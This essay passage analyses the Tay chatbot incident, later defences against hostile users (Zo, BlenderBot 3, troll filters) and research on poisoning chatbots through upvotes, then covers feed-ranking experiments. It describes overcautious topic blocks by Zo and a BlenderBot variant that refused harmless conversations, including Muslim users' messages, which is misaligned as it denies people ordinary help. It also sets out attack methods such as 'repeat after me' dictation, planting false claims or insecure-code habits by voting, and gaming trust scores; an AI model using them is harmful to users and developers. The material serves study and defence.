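Thomas's timeline also supports dictation. If Tay had been learning abuse quickly from ordinary conversation, the hours of trolling before 16:50 should have had a visible effect. Thomas saw plenty of tweets in that period that amused the trolls, but no sign that the trolls had corrupted the bot. This evidence isn't conclusive, because learning could take time to show and he didn't count offensive tweets hour by hour.

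The origin of the command is less clear. Fortune pointed out that chatbots had long repeated users' statements to keep them talking, as the earlier chatbot SmarterChild did. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas inferred that Microsoft had used rules from ALICE, a free chatbot library. His evidence is weak. When he typed "repeat after me" into a public version of ALICE, it answered with three dots, and it copied him only when he used a different command, "repeat this". Still, he is probably right that a programmer wrote the rule, because a bot would be unlikely to learn from casual chat to obey an order word for word.

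Users could similarly abuse Tay's ability to comment on pictures. Microsoft had invited people to send selfies for "fun but honest comments", and some users sent pictures that prompted inappropriate remarks about Hitler. These remarks do not necessarily show that Tay had learned from its users, since a program can put a cheerful caption on the wrong photograph without learning anything from the sender.

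### Stored phrases

Other tweets are harder to explain this way. During a fairly dull conversation, one user asked Tay whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. When a reporter for MIT Technology Review teased Tay for failing to answer a question about pop singers, it replied with a sexually violent remark about Taylor Swift.

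A chatbot can produce remarks like these by searching a store of earlier conversations. Suppose the store contains the question "did the moon landing really happen?" with the reply "it was made up". When a user asks whether the Holocaust really happened, the program matches the question to the one about the moon landing, because the wording is the most similar, and returns the same reply. That reply now denies the Holocaust, although none of the stored conversations mention it.

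The evidence that Tay worked in roughly this way is indirect and comes mostly from XiaoIce. Neff and Nagy describe both bots as storing and searching conversations and using them to rank possible answers, but they rely on an article about XiaoIce by the head of its team. The XiaoIce team claimed that its stored scenarios covered 51% of common human conversations. This evidence makes a similar design for Tay plausible, but related products can differ in important ways, including whether new conversations enter the store immediately. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay, called it "a search engine", which would fit this design, but nobody has verified the commenter's identity.

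Even if Tay did retrieve its replies, its users may not have taught it anything. The store may have contained only material that Microsoft had collected before launch, in which case the trolls had no effect on its contents. But if Microsoft added live conversations to the store, Tay could repeat one person's morning insult to a stranger that afternoon without any retraining.

To show this, an investigator would need an offensive reply to an innocent user and an earlier message, from someone else, with much the same wording. Thomas looked for similar evidence. He had first written that dictated phrases entered Tay's language system and came out again in later conversations, but he withdrew the claim after some searching because he found no example. He thought the Gervais reply was a typical machine-generated sentence, grammatical but absurd, that drew on a large body of text. New America's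 *The Perfect Tweetstorm* similarly attributes the Holocaust denial to word association, based on what Tay had met in training or after its release. Users could be responsible only if Tay met the phrase after its release.

Tay posted about 96,000 tweets before Microsoft stopped it. If one in a thousand had been offensive from the start, that would have made about 96 offensive tweets, enough for a day of headlines. People were also trying hard to provoke such replies and saving the worst of them. The shocking screenshots therefore don't show that Tay was getting worse.

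### Changed parameters

For Twitter to have literally taught Tay to be racist, as the usual account says, Microsoft would have had to train Tay's model on incoming messages during those 16 hours, changing its parameters so that it spoke differently to everyone. Many people imagine this process, called online learning, when they hear that account. It requires more than adding phrases to a store.

Microsoft encouraged this reading by writing about what happened "as it learns". But Tay could have "learned" without its parameters changing that day, by remembering things about individual users or by saving conversations for its developers to study later. The latter would fit a spokeswoman's earlier statement that whatever Tay learned would "inform future products". Remembering individual users could explain some of the bad replies. If Tay imitated the style of the person it was talking to, an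 abusive user would get abusive answers, and on Twitter everyone else could read them.

If a chatbot has learned to be offensive from an abusive user, we would also expect it to offend people who did nothing to cause this, and to continue after the abuser has left. Thomas quotes a developer whose small chatbot turned "casually racist" a day or two after he activated it. The developer traced the change through the logs to one especially vitriolic person. Months later the bot was much better but still occasionally said something racist. Nobody has published similar logs for Tay. Apparently nobody tested it from the outside either, although it was possible to ask Tay the same harmless questions from new accounts every hour and count the offensive answers.

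Tay's behaviour on 30 March is only weak evidence against lasting damage. Fortune noted that it wasn't posting racism or misogyny this time, but Microsoft had had a week to adjust it, and the second appearance was very short.

Users therefore probably dictated most of the worst tweets. A reasonable guess is that the strange unprompted ones came from retrieval or some other recombination of existing text. Outsiders have no good evidence that users changed Tay's parameters, but they can't rule it out.

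### Attack or design failure

Microsoft described the incident as an attack, which is accurate in that people on 4chan shared instructions for making Tay say offensive things. Lee also took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. People disagree about how much Microsoft should have foreseen.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that Microsoft should have expected Tay to misbehave. Their argument concerns learning software, which they define as any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. Developers can test an ordinary program before release and later trace an error to a particular piece of code, because the code doesn't change. They can't know how a program that keeps changing will behave. Miller and colleagues conclude that developers should assume such software will misbehave, and that releasing it brings "an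 additional burden of care". They made a similar argument in 2008, when they called ignorance of an artificial agent's future behaviour an ethical lapse in itself.

They think Microsoft should have experimented with volunteers and controlled what the bot took in. People should also have monitored Tay closely, especially on its first day, so that the public never saw the offensive tweets. They want something like the review boards that approve university research on human subjects, and better laws to protect the public.

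For that to work, the monitors would have had to approve tweets before Tay posted them. At 100 tweets a minute and six seconds per tweet, this would have taken ten people working at once. That seems affordable for a company of Microsoft's size on a day when it expected to learn a lot. Approving each tweet would have made the bot slower and less impressive. Microsoft could also have limited the number of conversations.

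If most of the harm came from a fixed command, though, the unpredictability of learning software was not the main cause. A tester could have typed "repeat after me" before the launch and seen what happened. Thomas accordingly blamed a failure of ordinary quality assurance. If he is right, Microsoft's mistake was more avoidable than Miller and colleagues suggest, and Tay is weaker evidence for their claim that learning software needs special rules. Their advice on testing and monitoring would still have helped.

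Other critics thought the choice of platform was careless. The designer Caroline Sinders, whom Neff and Nagy quote, wrote that a bot that "can be taught to be racist" has a design flaw, and that Microsoft had released this one on a site with a long history of harassment. A 2001 study of conversations with chatbots, which Neff and Nagy also cite, had already found people being rude and domineering. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson was milder, writing in *Bot authoring is not tool building* (2016) that Microsoft "certainly should have known better" but did own up to its mistake.

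Neff and Nagy read 1,000 tweets about Tay and found two main reactions, one treating it as a victim of bad people and the other as a dangerous machine. They find both inadequate. They think the program, its designers, its users and the platform jointly produced the behaviour, though they don't set out to explain how Tay broke down or to prove Microsoft at fault. As evidence they cite XiaoIce, whose functionally similar code had worked well in China on less public social networks.

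The comparison has obvious weaknesses, since the two bots had different users and languages and may have had different filters, but the point about publicity is a good one. A user who tricks a bot in a private chat gets one rude message. On Twitter, the same trick produced a tweet from an account that carried Microsoft's name, which the user could show to thousands of people. Microsoft had evidence that its technology worked among people who mostly wanted to chat, but much less reason to think it would work in front of an audience that wanted it to fail.

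### Whether the attack was poisoning

Security specialists usually classify Tay as a case of poisoning, in which attackers manipulate a system's learning. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?* uses it as an example. The best-known classification is in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* reproduces the ATLAS entry. According to the entry, Tay trained on its own conversations, and users coordinated to exploit this feedback loop. They used "repeat after me" to skew its dataset towards offensive language, which Tay then produced unprompted in conversations with innocent users.

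This is close to the claim that Thomas made and then withdrew. The entry describes a coherent attack, in which the tweets users dictated to Tay could have entered its training data and made a model trained on them more offensive. Public evidence supports the first step, that users made Tay repeat things. Tay also posted some unprompted offensive replies, but nobody has shown that the dictation caused them.

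Microsoft knows how Tay worked and has collaborated with MITRE on ATLAS (MITRE, 2023), but an earlier version of the catalogue suggests that the Tay entry rests on less evidence than this collaboration might imply. The *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, from which ATLAS developed, lists 11 cases and names who reported each one except Tay. Its only sources for Tay are Microsoft's apology and a magazine article. The apology mentions a vulnerability but doesn't claim that anyone had corrupted the training data.

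Whether the abuse of Tay counts as "poisoning" depends on the mechanism. In NIST's terminology, a person who tells a chatbot to repeat a slogan, and leaves no trace in the system, has carried out only a direct prompting attack. If Tay stored live conversations and drew on them when replying to other people, the abuse could fairly be called poisoning in a broad sense, even though no parameters changed. If Microsoft trained the model on the abuse while Tay was online, it was poisoning in the strict sense.

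The label is therefore wrong for the dictated tweets unless they affected what Tay later said to someone else. The trolls may well have believed they were corrupting Tay, and journalists who saw only the screenshots had little reason to doubt it. Microsoft could settle the question by disclosing whether one user's message could change Tay's replies to another user on the same day.

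## Defending learning systems against hostile users, 2016 to 2026

### Zo and the blocked topics

In December 2016, nine months after it shut down Tay, Microsoft released another chatbot, Zo. A spokesperson told Fortune that Zo was part of Microsoft's research into conversation (Vanian, 2016). Zo was much more cautious than Tay. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*, Zo wouldn't discuss Brexit or Black Lives Matter. When asked whether Hillary Clinton was a crook, it replied that politics is "something you're not supposed to casually discuss".

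Software can block a topic simply by checking each message against a list of words and sending a stock refusal if it finds one, whatever the rest of the message says. In Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, a writer who had chatted with Zo for over a year describes telling it "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim". Zo replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. Without "for being Muslim", the same message got sympathy and a question about what had happened. Zo also dismissed a remark about a song played at a bar mitzvah, but chatted about going to church on Sunday.

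Quartz noticed that trolls had used nearly all the blocked subjects against Tay. The block therefore often harmed members of the groups the trolls had insulted. Microsoft said it was protecting Zo from exploitation but wouldn't explain the bar mitzvah case. Some of the refusals softened after Quartz asked about them.

The block also failed at times. Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits* reports that BuzzFeed News journalists got Zo to call the Qur'an "very violent". Microsoft said it had since corrected the error.

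Other developers made similar trade-offs. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) describes a public word list that Twitter bots use to discard any tweet containing a listed string of letters, even inside a longer word. Such lists may include a slur that is also the first four letters of "Pakistan". The list's creator said he was willing to lose the country's name to miss fewer slurs. Schlesinger and colleagues object that this makes a whole country and its diaspora invisible. They would prefer to train chatbots on many kinds of conversation about race, which would take far more work than writing a list.

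A word list limits what a bot says, but a bot that learns from its users also needs some control over what it learns. Pandorabots, a chatbot hosting company, let its bots remember details within one conversation but required a human supervisor to approve anything they would retain for all users. Its chief executive, Lauren Kunze, told Quartz that 4chan trolls had organised several attempts to corrupt its bot Mitsuku and that all had failed. Kunze had a commercial interest in saying so, and Quartz gives no details of the attempts, but human approval would stop the kind of attack that many people believe happened to Tay.

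Someone has to approve what the system keeps. Microsoft said that Zo was handling over 100 million conversations. If one in a hundred contained something worth keeping, a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need about 2,800 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. Microsoft could easily have paid for that, but a reviewer working at that speed could spot slurs and would rarely have time to check facts.

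### BlenderBot 3

In August 2022 Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website for American adults, partly so that they would find its faults. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *BlenderBot 3* that paid workers talk about whatever their instructions suggest, which may not be what the public wants to discuss. Users could give each message a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and choose a reason for a thumbs-down, such as "off topic" or "rude". Meta planned to retrain the model on these conversations in large batches.

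Within days of BlenderBot's launch, Hearing (2022) reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* that it had shown signs of antisemitism and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. The failures resembled Tay's, but BlenderBot wasn't learning online, so the public almost certainly hadn't taught it these things. They more likely came from its original training data or from web pages it searched while composing replies.

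In a note added to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the company's head of fundamental AI research wrote that users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 messages as inappropriate. That rate is low, but it amounts to about 290 messages, enough to cause bad press. It is probably an undercount, because most people who see a bad reply don't report it. When Meta later paid annotators to judge a sample of the bot's messages, they found 1.1% inappropriate, about ten times the share that users had flagged.

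### Telling helpers from trolls

To retrain on the public's feedback, Meta needed to know which feedback to ignore. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared several ways of deciding this. They call well-meaning users "helpers" and all others "trolls", including some who are merely careless.

In their main test, SafetyMix, Ju and colleagues used real messages written by paid workers, with known correct labels of "safe" or "unsafe". They assigned about ten messages to each imaginary user and corrupted the trolls' labels, flipping 80% of them for a standard troll. They then trained a classifier on 200 messages, half of them from trolls, and counted its errors on 1,000 clean ones.

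Most of the filters start by comparing each message's label with the prediction of a model that never trained on that message. To get these predictions, the developer splits the training messages into several parts, trains a model on all but one part, has it predict the labels of the part left out, and repeats this for every part. A label that contradicts the prediction is suspicious. This check uses agreement among users indirectly, since two people don't need to have rated the same message as long as they have rated similar ones.

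A filter can apply the check to single messages or to people. One of Ju and colleagues' methods does both with a score. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives to the label the user chose for message x. Then

score(x) = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · (average f of the same user's other messages)

and the filter removes messages with low scores. Suppose α is 0.5 and the model is only slightly inclined to accept a label, so that f(x) = 0.6. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.75. If they average 0.2, it is 0.4, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 throws the label out. The same doubtful label survives or not depending on who supplied it.

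The best results came from a blunter method, which first removed everyone who disagreed with the predictions too often and then removed the remaining users' suspicious messages one by one.

| Filter | Helpers only | Half standard trolls | Half "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
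| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing both suspicious users and suspicious messages undid most of the damage done by standard trolls. This filter caught 83% of the troll examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed were troll examples. When every user was a helper, it still removed some honest labels and led to slightly more errors than using no filter.

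The results for gaslight trolls, in the last column, are more worrying. These trolls send only offensive messages that are hard to recognise, for instance because they contain no swear words, and mark them all as safe. Every filter in the table that had to infer which users were trolls did worse than no filter. Ju and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind to offset the trolls' labels. The message-level filter found just 12% of the gaslight examples, and 71% of what it removed was not gaslight examples.

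The test was very small, with about 20 simulated users in each run, and few real products can have trolls as half of their users. Ju and colleagues also tried two of the methods on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. Considering the rest of a user's behaviour again helped to identify bad messages, but this test didn't involve ratings. They also didn't study repeated rounds of retraining, in which a filter's mistakes could build up or be corrected.

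### What the public's ratings were worth

Xu, Ju and colleagues had much more data from real users for *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). They analysed about 228,000 conversations with BlenderBot 3 from August to November 2022 and used them to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. They counted a conversation as adversarial if safety software had flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this standard, which they admit is fairly arbitrary, about 26% were adversarial.

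The number of hostile users seems to have depended heavily on publicity. Before the launch, Meta recruited some users through a small advertising campaign, and their conversations were much less adversarial. After the news coverage, many people wanted to discuss divisive politics or Meta's chief executive. This fits Neff and Nagy's comparison of Tay with XiaoIce, in which similar technology fared worse with a more public audience.

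People who were rude to the bot didn't necessarily rate its messages dishonestly. Paid annotators agreed with 92% of the thumbs-up ratings in ordinary conversations and 81% in adversarial ones. But they also approved of 85% and 77%, respectively, of the messages that nobody had rated, so a thumbs-up was only weak evidence that a message was good. Complaints were more informative but still noisy, since the annotators thought 46% of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate were good.

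Xu and colleagues then trained models to predict whether a message was good. A model trained on 94,000 public ratings was right 80.7% of the time, and removing suspicious users' ratings raised this to 82.0%. A model trained on 23,000 ratings from paid annotators reached 88.8%, though this comparison somewhat favours the paid ratings because annotators also supplied the test's correct answers. Filtering out suspicious users helped far less than it had in SafetyMix, perhaps because most bad ratings came from carelessness or honest disagreement, which don't make a user stand out.

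Annotators rated 94.4% of the finished BlenderBot 3x's replies as good, compared with 85.3% for its predecessor. It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the defences against trolls, because Xu and colleagues also used paid annotations and new safety software, and discarded favourable examples from users who had written anything unsafe. In tests on a smaller model, adding users' own messages as examples to imitate, which is how Tay is usually said to have learned, reduced the share of good replies from about 83% to 79%, as estimated by one of the team's rating models.

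Training on ratings alone hadn't made the small model any safer in the most hostile conversations, so Xu and colleagues taught it a stock reply for unsafe ones. It became almost perfectly safe by their measure, but, like Zo, it also deflected harmless conversations, and its quality score fell from 90% to 40%. They restored the score by varying the reply and training the model not to use it where it wasn't needed. A developer could similarly test a word list on harmless messages from the people it is most likely to shut out.

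### Why ratings are cheap to poison

Most people never rate a chatbot's replies, so those who do have unusual influence. If 1% of ordinary users rate replies, 200 people who always rate have as much influence as 20,000 ordinary users. BlenderBot 3's users rated about 4.5% of its messages, so someone who rated every message would have counted as much as about 22 typical users.

The attackers' share of all ratings is

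m / (m + r · n)

where m attackers always rate and n ordinary users rate a fraction r of the time. This assumes that everyone sees the same number of replies. With a million ordinary users and r = 0.01, the 200 attackers supply 200 out of 10,200 ratings, or about 2%. That may seem harmless. But suppose they all ask about one small company, and only 5,000 ordinary users ever do so. Those users supply 50 ratings, so the attackers have 80% of the ratings on that subject.

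Recommenders face the same problem, and sellers have a reason to exploit it. If a product has 40 honest ratings that average 3.5 stars, 20 fake five-star ratings raise the average to 4.0. Some recommenders are harder to fool this way because they rely on ratings from people whose tastes are similar to the user's. Fake accounts can still fool them by first rating popular items much as everyone else does, so that the system treats the accounts as similar to many real people, and then giving the seller's item top marks.

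A film promoted this way is already in the catalogue. A chatbot's users can only rate what it has written, so they might seem unable to teach it a claim it wouldn't make on its own.

### Planting claims by voting

In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues tested whether that restriction protects a language model. They assumed an attacker with an ordinary account, who can write prompts and vote on replies but can't write the replies or change the training data directly. Because the model's replies vary, the attacker can ask questions that sometimes produce a false claim and upvote it when it appears. If the company later trains on those votes, the model may become more likely to make the claim in other conversations.

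They simulated such votes and mixed them with ordinary feedback, mostly in training sets of 2,000 examples, 200 of them hostile. The main model was small and freely available, with about 7 billion parameters. One planted claim concerned an animal that doesn't exist. When the model had to choose between two statements about the animal, it picked the false one 5% of the time before training and up to 65% afterwards. For made-up financial news, which the model was evidently unsure about to begin with, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%.

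Adding about 10,000 ordinary votes to 100 hostile ones did little to protect the model, which still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the hostile votes all push the model in the same direction, while most ordinary votes concern other subjects and so don't counteract them. If this holds for larger systems, a chatbot with many more users isn't necessarily much harder to attack. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the attack.

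These are forced choices between two answers, however, and people rarely talk to a chatbot that way. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions, the model's answers mostly left out the planted claims about the animal and the news, even after training on up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them hostile. In an early trial with 5,000 hostile votes out of 10,000, 16% of its answers repeated the planted content, but an attack on that scale would be much easier to spot.

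Insecure code was an exception. After 200 hostile votes, 60% of the model's answers to open programming tasks left out a standard security check. Hillel and colleagues think this was easier because the model could already write the code both ways and only its preference had to change, whereas the invented animal contradicted what it had learned. If so, voters can change a model's habits more easily than its factual knowledge, and habits such as careless coding can do a lot of harm.

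The restriction on the attacker mattered. When Hillel and colleagues wrote the hostile training examples themselves, the model gave the planted answer to 93% of open questions. The training method may matter too. With another common method, they report effects of 11% on forced choices and 5% on open questions. They describe these effects as comparable to the main results, but the effects look much weaker.

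None of this shows that anyone has planted a claim in a commercial chatbot by voting. Hillel and colleagues worked with open models and couldn't test the safeguards that companies keep private, though they warned the major providers. An outsider would also struggle to confirm a real attack, because a chatbot that repeats a falsehood may have picked it up from a web page, and only the company can trace the votes.

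### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to limit how much each person's feedback counts. If a company uses at most five ratings per account in each round of training, an attacker who needs 200 in one round has to open 40 accounts. Stricter identity checks would make those accounts harder to open, but they would also put off people with good reasons to stay anonymous. The limit also discards most of the feedback from a conscientious expert who corrects the chatbot all day.

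Trust scores, like those of Ju and colleagues, give more weight to ratings from reliable users. An attacker can earn trust by rating honestly 90 times and dishonestly ten times. If honest users also disagree with the model about a tenth of the time, the attacker's account looks normal. Trust scores also don't help against sincere users who reward flattery, because these users tend to agree with each other.

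Removing individual unusual ratings would catch some of the patient attacker's votes, but it could also remove accurate corrections that are unusual only because the model is out of date. For example, someone who knows that a company replaced its chief executive yesterday will contradict the model and nearly all of its training data.

Delaying a release so that people can review the new version leaves known mistakes in place for longer. The review has to be specific to be of much use, since Hillel and colleagues' poisoned models did as well as before on general knowledge. A reviewer could start with subjects that have suddenly attracted many votes and compare how the old and new versions answer open questions about them. Paid annotators could also check a sample of the ratings, but this adds expense and brings back the narrowness that Meta had hoped to escape by asking the public.

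The most troubling harm is to honest minorities, because these filters treat users as trustworthy when their ratings agree with the rest of the data. Suppose Zo had had rating buttons, and 3% of its users were Muslims who gave a thumbs-down whenever it refused to talk about their religion. Most other users might approve of a polite refusal. A model trained on everyone's ratings would then predict approval, and the filter could remove the Muslim users' ratings as suspicious. The next version would keep refusing, and Microsoft would see almost unanimous approval in the remaining ratings. A reviewer could catch the mistake by reading a sample of the discarded ratings, but only if they recognised that the Muslim users' ratings were honest.

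## Field experiments on engagement-ranked feeds, 2020 to 2026

Filtering out hostile users would do little to improve a social media feed that ranks posts by engagement, because most of the clicks behind the ranking are made in good faith. Critics make two complaints about these feeds that are easy to confuse. One is that the feeds serve people badly by showing them posts that hold their attention but that they don't value. The other is that the feeds change people, for instance by making them more extreme or more hostile to political opponents. A feed could do either without the other. For example, someone could regret the time they spend on a feed every evening without changing how they vote.

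Researchers have tested both complaints with randomised experiments, usually by comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows recent posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. A chronological feed is a convenient baseline because it doesn't predict engagement. But it isn't neutral, because accounts that post often take up more of it, and earlier recommendations may have influenced whom the person follows.

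### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

In 2020 a group of academics and researchers from Facebook, now Meta, began a joint study of the American presidential election. Under their agreement, Meta could reject the academics' designs only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published (Center for Social Media and Politics, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, 2023). Michael Wagner, a professor whose job was to evaluate the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence (Iyer, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 2023).

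Guess, Malhotra and Pan led the best-known experiment. The team recruited adults through invitations at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, it gave a randomly chosen group a chronological feed and left the others with the usual ranking.

People with the chronological feed used the platforms less. The participants were already keen users, and those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American monthly user. The chronological group spent 37% more than that average, or about a fifth less than the ranked group. Some of that time went to competitors, with Iyer reporting that the chronological group spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

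On Facebook, switching from the ranked feed to a chronological one cut uncivil posts by 43%, from 3.2% of the average feed to about 1.8%. But posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8%, from 2.6% to about 4.4%, and political posts rose by 15.2%. On Instagram the increases were smaller and incivility didn't fall. Engagement ranking therefore didn't make everything about Facebook's feed worse. A likely explanation is that Facebook's ranking demoted some sources as well as predicting engagement, and the chronological feed removed that safeguard.

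After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in political knowledge, issue polarisation (how far apart the two sides are on policy) or affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one). Iyer adds that turnout did not differ either.

Two more experiments over the same period made narrower changes to the feed. One removed every reshared post, a much blunter version of the limit on "deep" reshares that a Facebook data scientist had proposed in 2019. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics, this cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, as expected from that proposal, but it also cut political news by more than half. Guess explained that trustworthy news is even more common among reshares than untrustworthy news. Participants knew less about current events as a result, and polarisation didn't change.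 The other experiment, led by Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and Wojcieszak and reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), reduced posts from friends, pages and groups on the participant's own political side by about a third. This also reduced exposure to uncivil posts and to sources that repeatedly spread misinformation, but it had no measurable effect on any of the eight political attitudes that the researchers had chosen in advance.

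These null results are narrower than they may seem. Suppose that a is the attitude a person would have if ranked feeds had never existed, h is the effect of everything that ranked feeds did before the experiment, and r is the effect of ranking during the three months themselves. Then, on average,

ranked group: a + h + r

chronological group: a + h

and the difference between the groups is r. The experiments suggest that r was close to zero. They can't measure h, because both groups have it.

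h could include quite a lot. Most participants had used the platforms for years. Publishers and parties had adapted to the ranking, and their posts appear in a chronological feed too. If Facebook's 2018 formula made a Polish party's posts more negative, its followers would have seen negative posts in either feed. Participants' friends still had ranked feeds and passed on what they found there. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side, said they didn't know why attitudes hadn't changed. They suggested that three months may have been too short, that the platforms had been around for so long, or that people get their politics from many other sources.

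### Emergency changes to the ranked feed

The comparison had another problem, which the original paper didn't report. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment to limit false claims about voter fraud. The control group's ranked feed therefore differed from Facebook's ordinary feed for at least part of the experiment.

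Bagchi and colleagues used separate data from Meta to track views of more than a thousand news outlets. The share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in a period that began on election day, 3 November, and lasted into March, covering 51 of the experiment's 91 days. They conclude that the temporary changes may explain a considerable part of the ranked feed's apparent advantage on misinformation.

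The emergency changes probably don't explain the whole difference between the feeds. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one (equivalently, 68.8% more in the chronological feed). Even if the emergency changes caused the entire 24% drop and had been in force from the first day, the ranked feed without them would have had about 78% (0.591 / 0.76) as much untrustworthy content as the chronological feed, which is still 22% less. This is only a rough check, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, and the changes may have suppressed more than 24% if false stories surged after the election.

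The correction also affects how to read the results on attitudes. For about half its length, the experiment compared a chronological feed with a ranking that Facebook had deliberately cleaned up, so any harm from the ordinary ranking would have been harder to detect. Outsiders still don't know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. Facebook later withdrew them, and some employees have claimed it did so to promote growth.

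### What Twitter users said they wanted

The Meta experiments mainly test whether feeds change people. Asking people about the posts in their feed helps show whether it serves them badly. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Around that time, Twitter's ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and whether a user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes.

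Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed while hiding the page from them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed, then showed the participant all of these tweets in random order. For each tweet, the participant answered questions about the author's emotions, their own emotions and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said how partisan it was, whether the author was hostile to the other side and how it made them feel about that side.

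The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the answers vary. If answers form a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 SD moves the middle person to about where the 68th percentile was.

| Measure | Ranked compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
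| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Readers reported more of all four emotions in the survey (happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety) when they read the ranked tweets. Milli and colleagues had expected them to be happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for whether people come back. Since readers might misjudge a tweet author's anger, the researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets, and its labels gave similar results.

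The last two rows are the most relevant to proxy drift. Twitter's proxy was engagement, and one reasonable version of the goal is to show people tweets they would choose to see. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed increased engagement, making people spend more time on the platform than the chronological feed did. But readers said they wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's. This is what one would expect if Twitter had optimised for engagement past the point where more engagement meant more value to readers.

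A study of attitudes can't show whether a ranking serves its users' preferences. Facebook's ranking could have harmed politics by making users more polarised, even if they valued every post it showed them. It could also have had no effect on polarisation while filling their feeds with posts they would rather not see. Milli and colleagues measured users' preferences separately from their engagement, for the same people and under both rankings.

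Still, across all tweets, people slightly preferred what the ranking chose, which suggests that it did better than the chronological feed on non-political subjects. The evidence for drift concerns politics, and the effect there is modest, so it would be wrong to cite this study as proof that Twitter showed people things they didn't want.

A survey answer is also a proxy, since people may give whichever answer sounds respectable. The study compared two feeds at one moment, so it can't show whether the gap widened as Twitter retrained its models. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and they had to give an opinion on every tweet, including those they would normally have scrolled past. If years of recommendations had already led them to follow angrier accounts, their chronological feeds were angrier too, and the comparison would understate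 the ranking's full effect.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Later in 2023 another experiment tested that last possibility. Twitter had become X by then, and its users could choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) worked independently of X and recruited American users through the polling company YouGov. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two settings and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

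The Meta experiment could only measure the effect of switching the algorithm off. On X, 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could also measure the effect of switching the algorithm on. They compared participants only with others who had started on the same feed. For example, they compared people who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one with people who stayed on the chronological feed.

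| Measure | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD (not significant) |
| View that the investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |
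| Conservative accounts among those followed | +0.17 SD | +0.01 SD (not significant) |

Switching users from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved their opinions on current issues in a conservative direction. The effects were small but visible in the raw answers. For example, 41% of those who switched expressed a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shift came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Attachment to a party and hostility toward the other party did not measurably increase.

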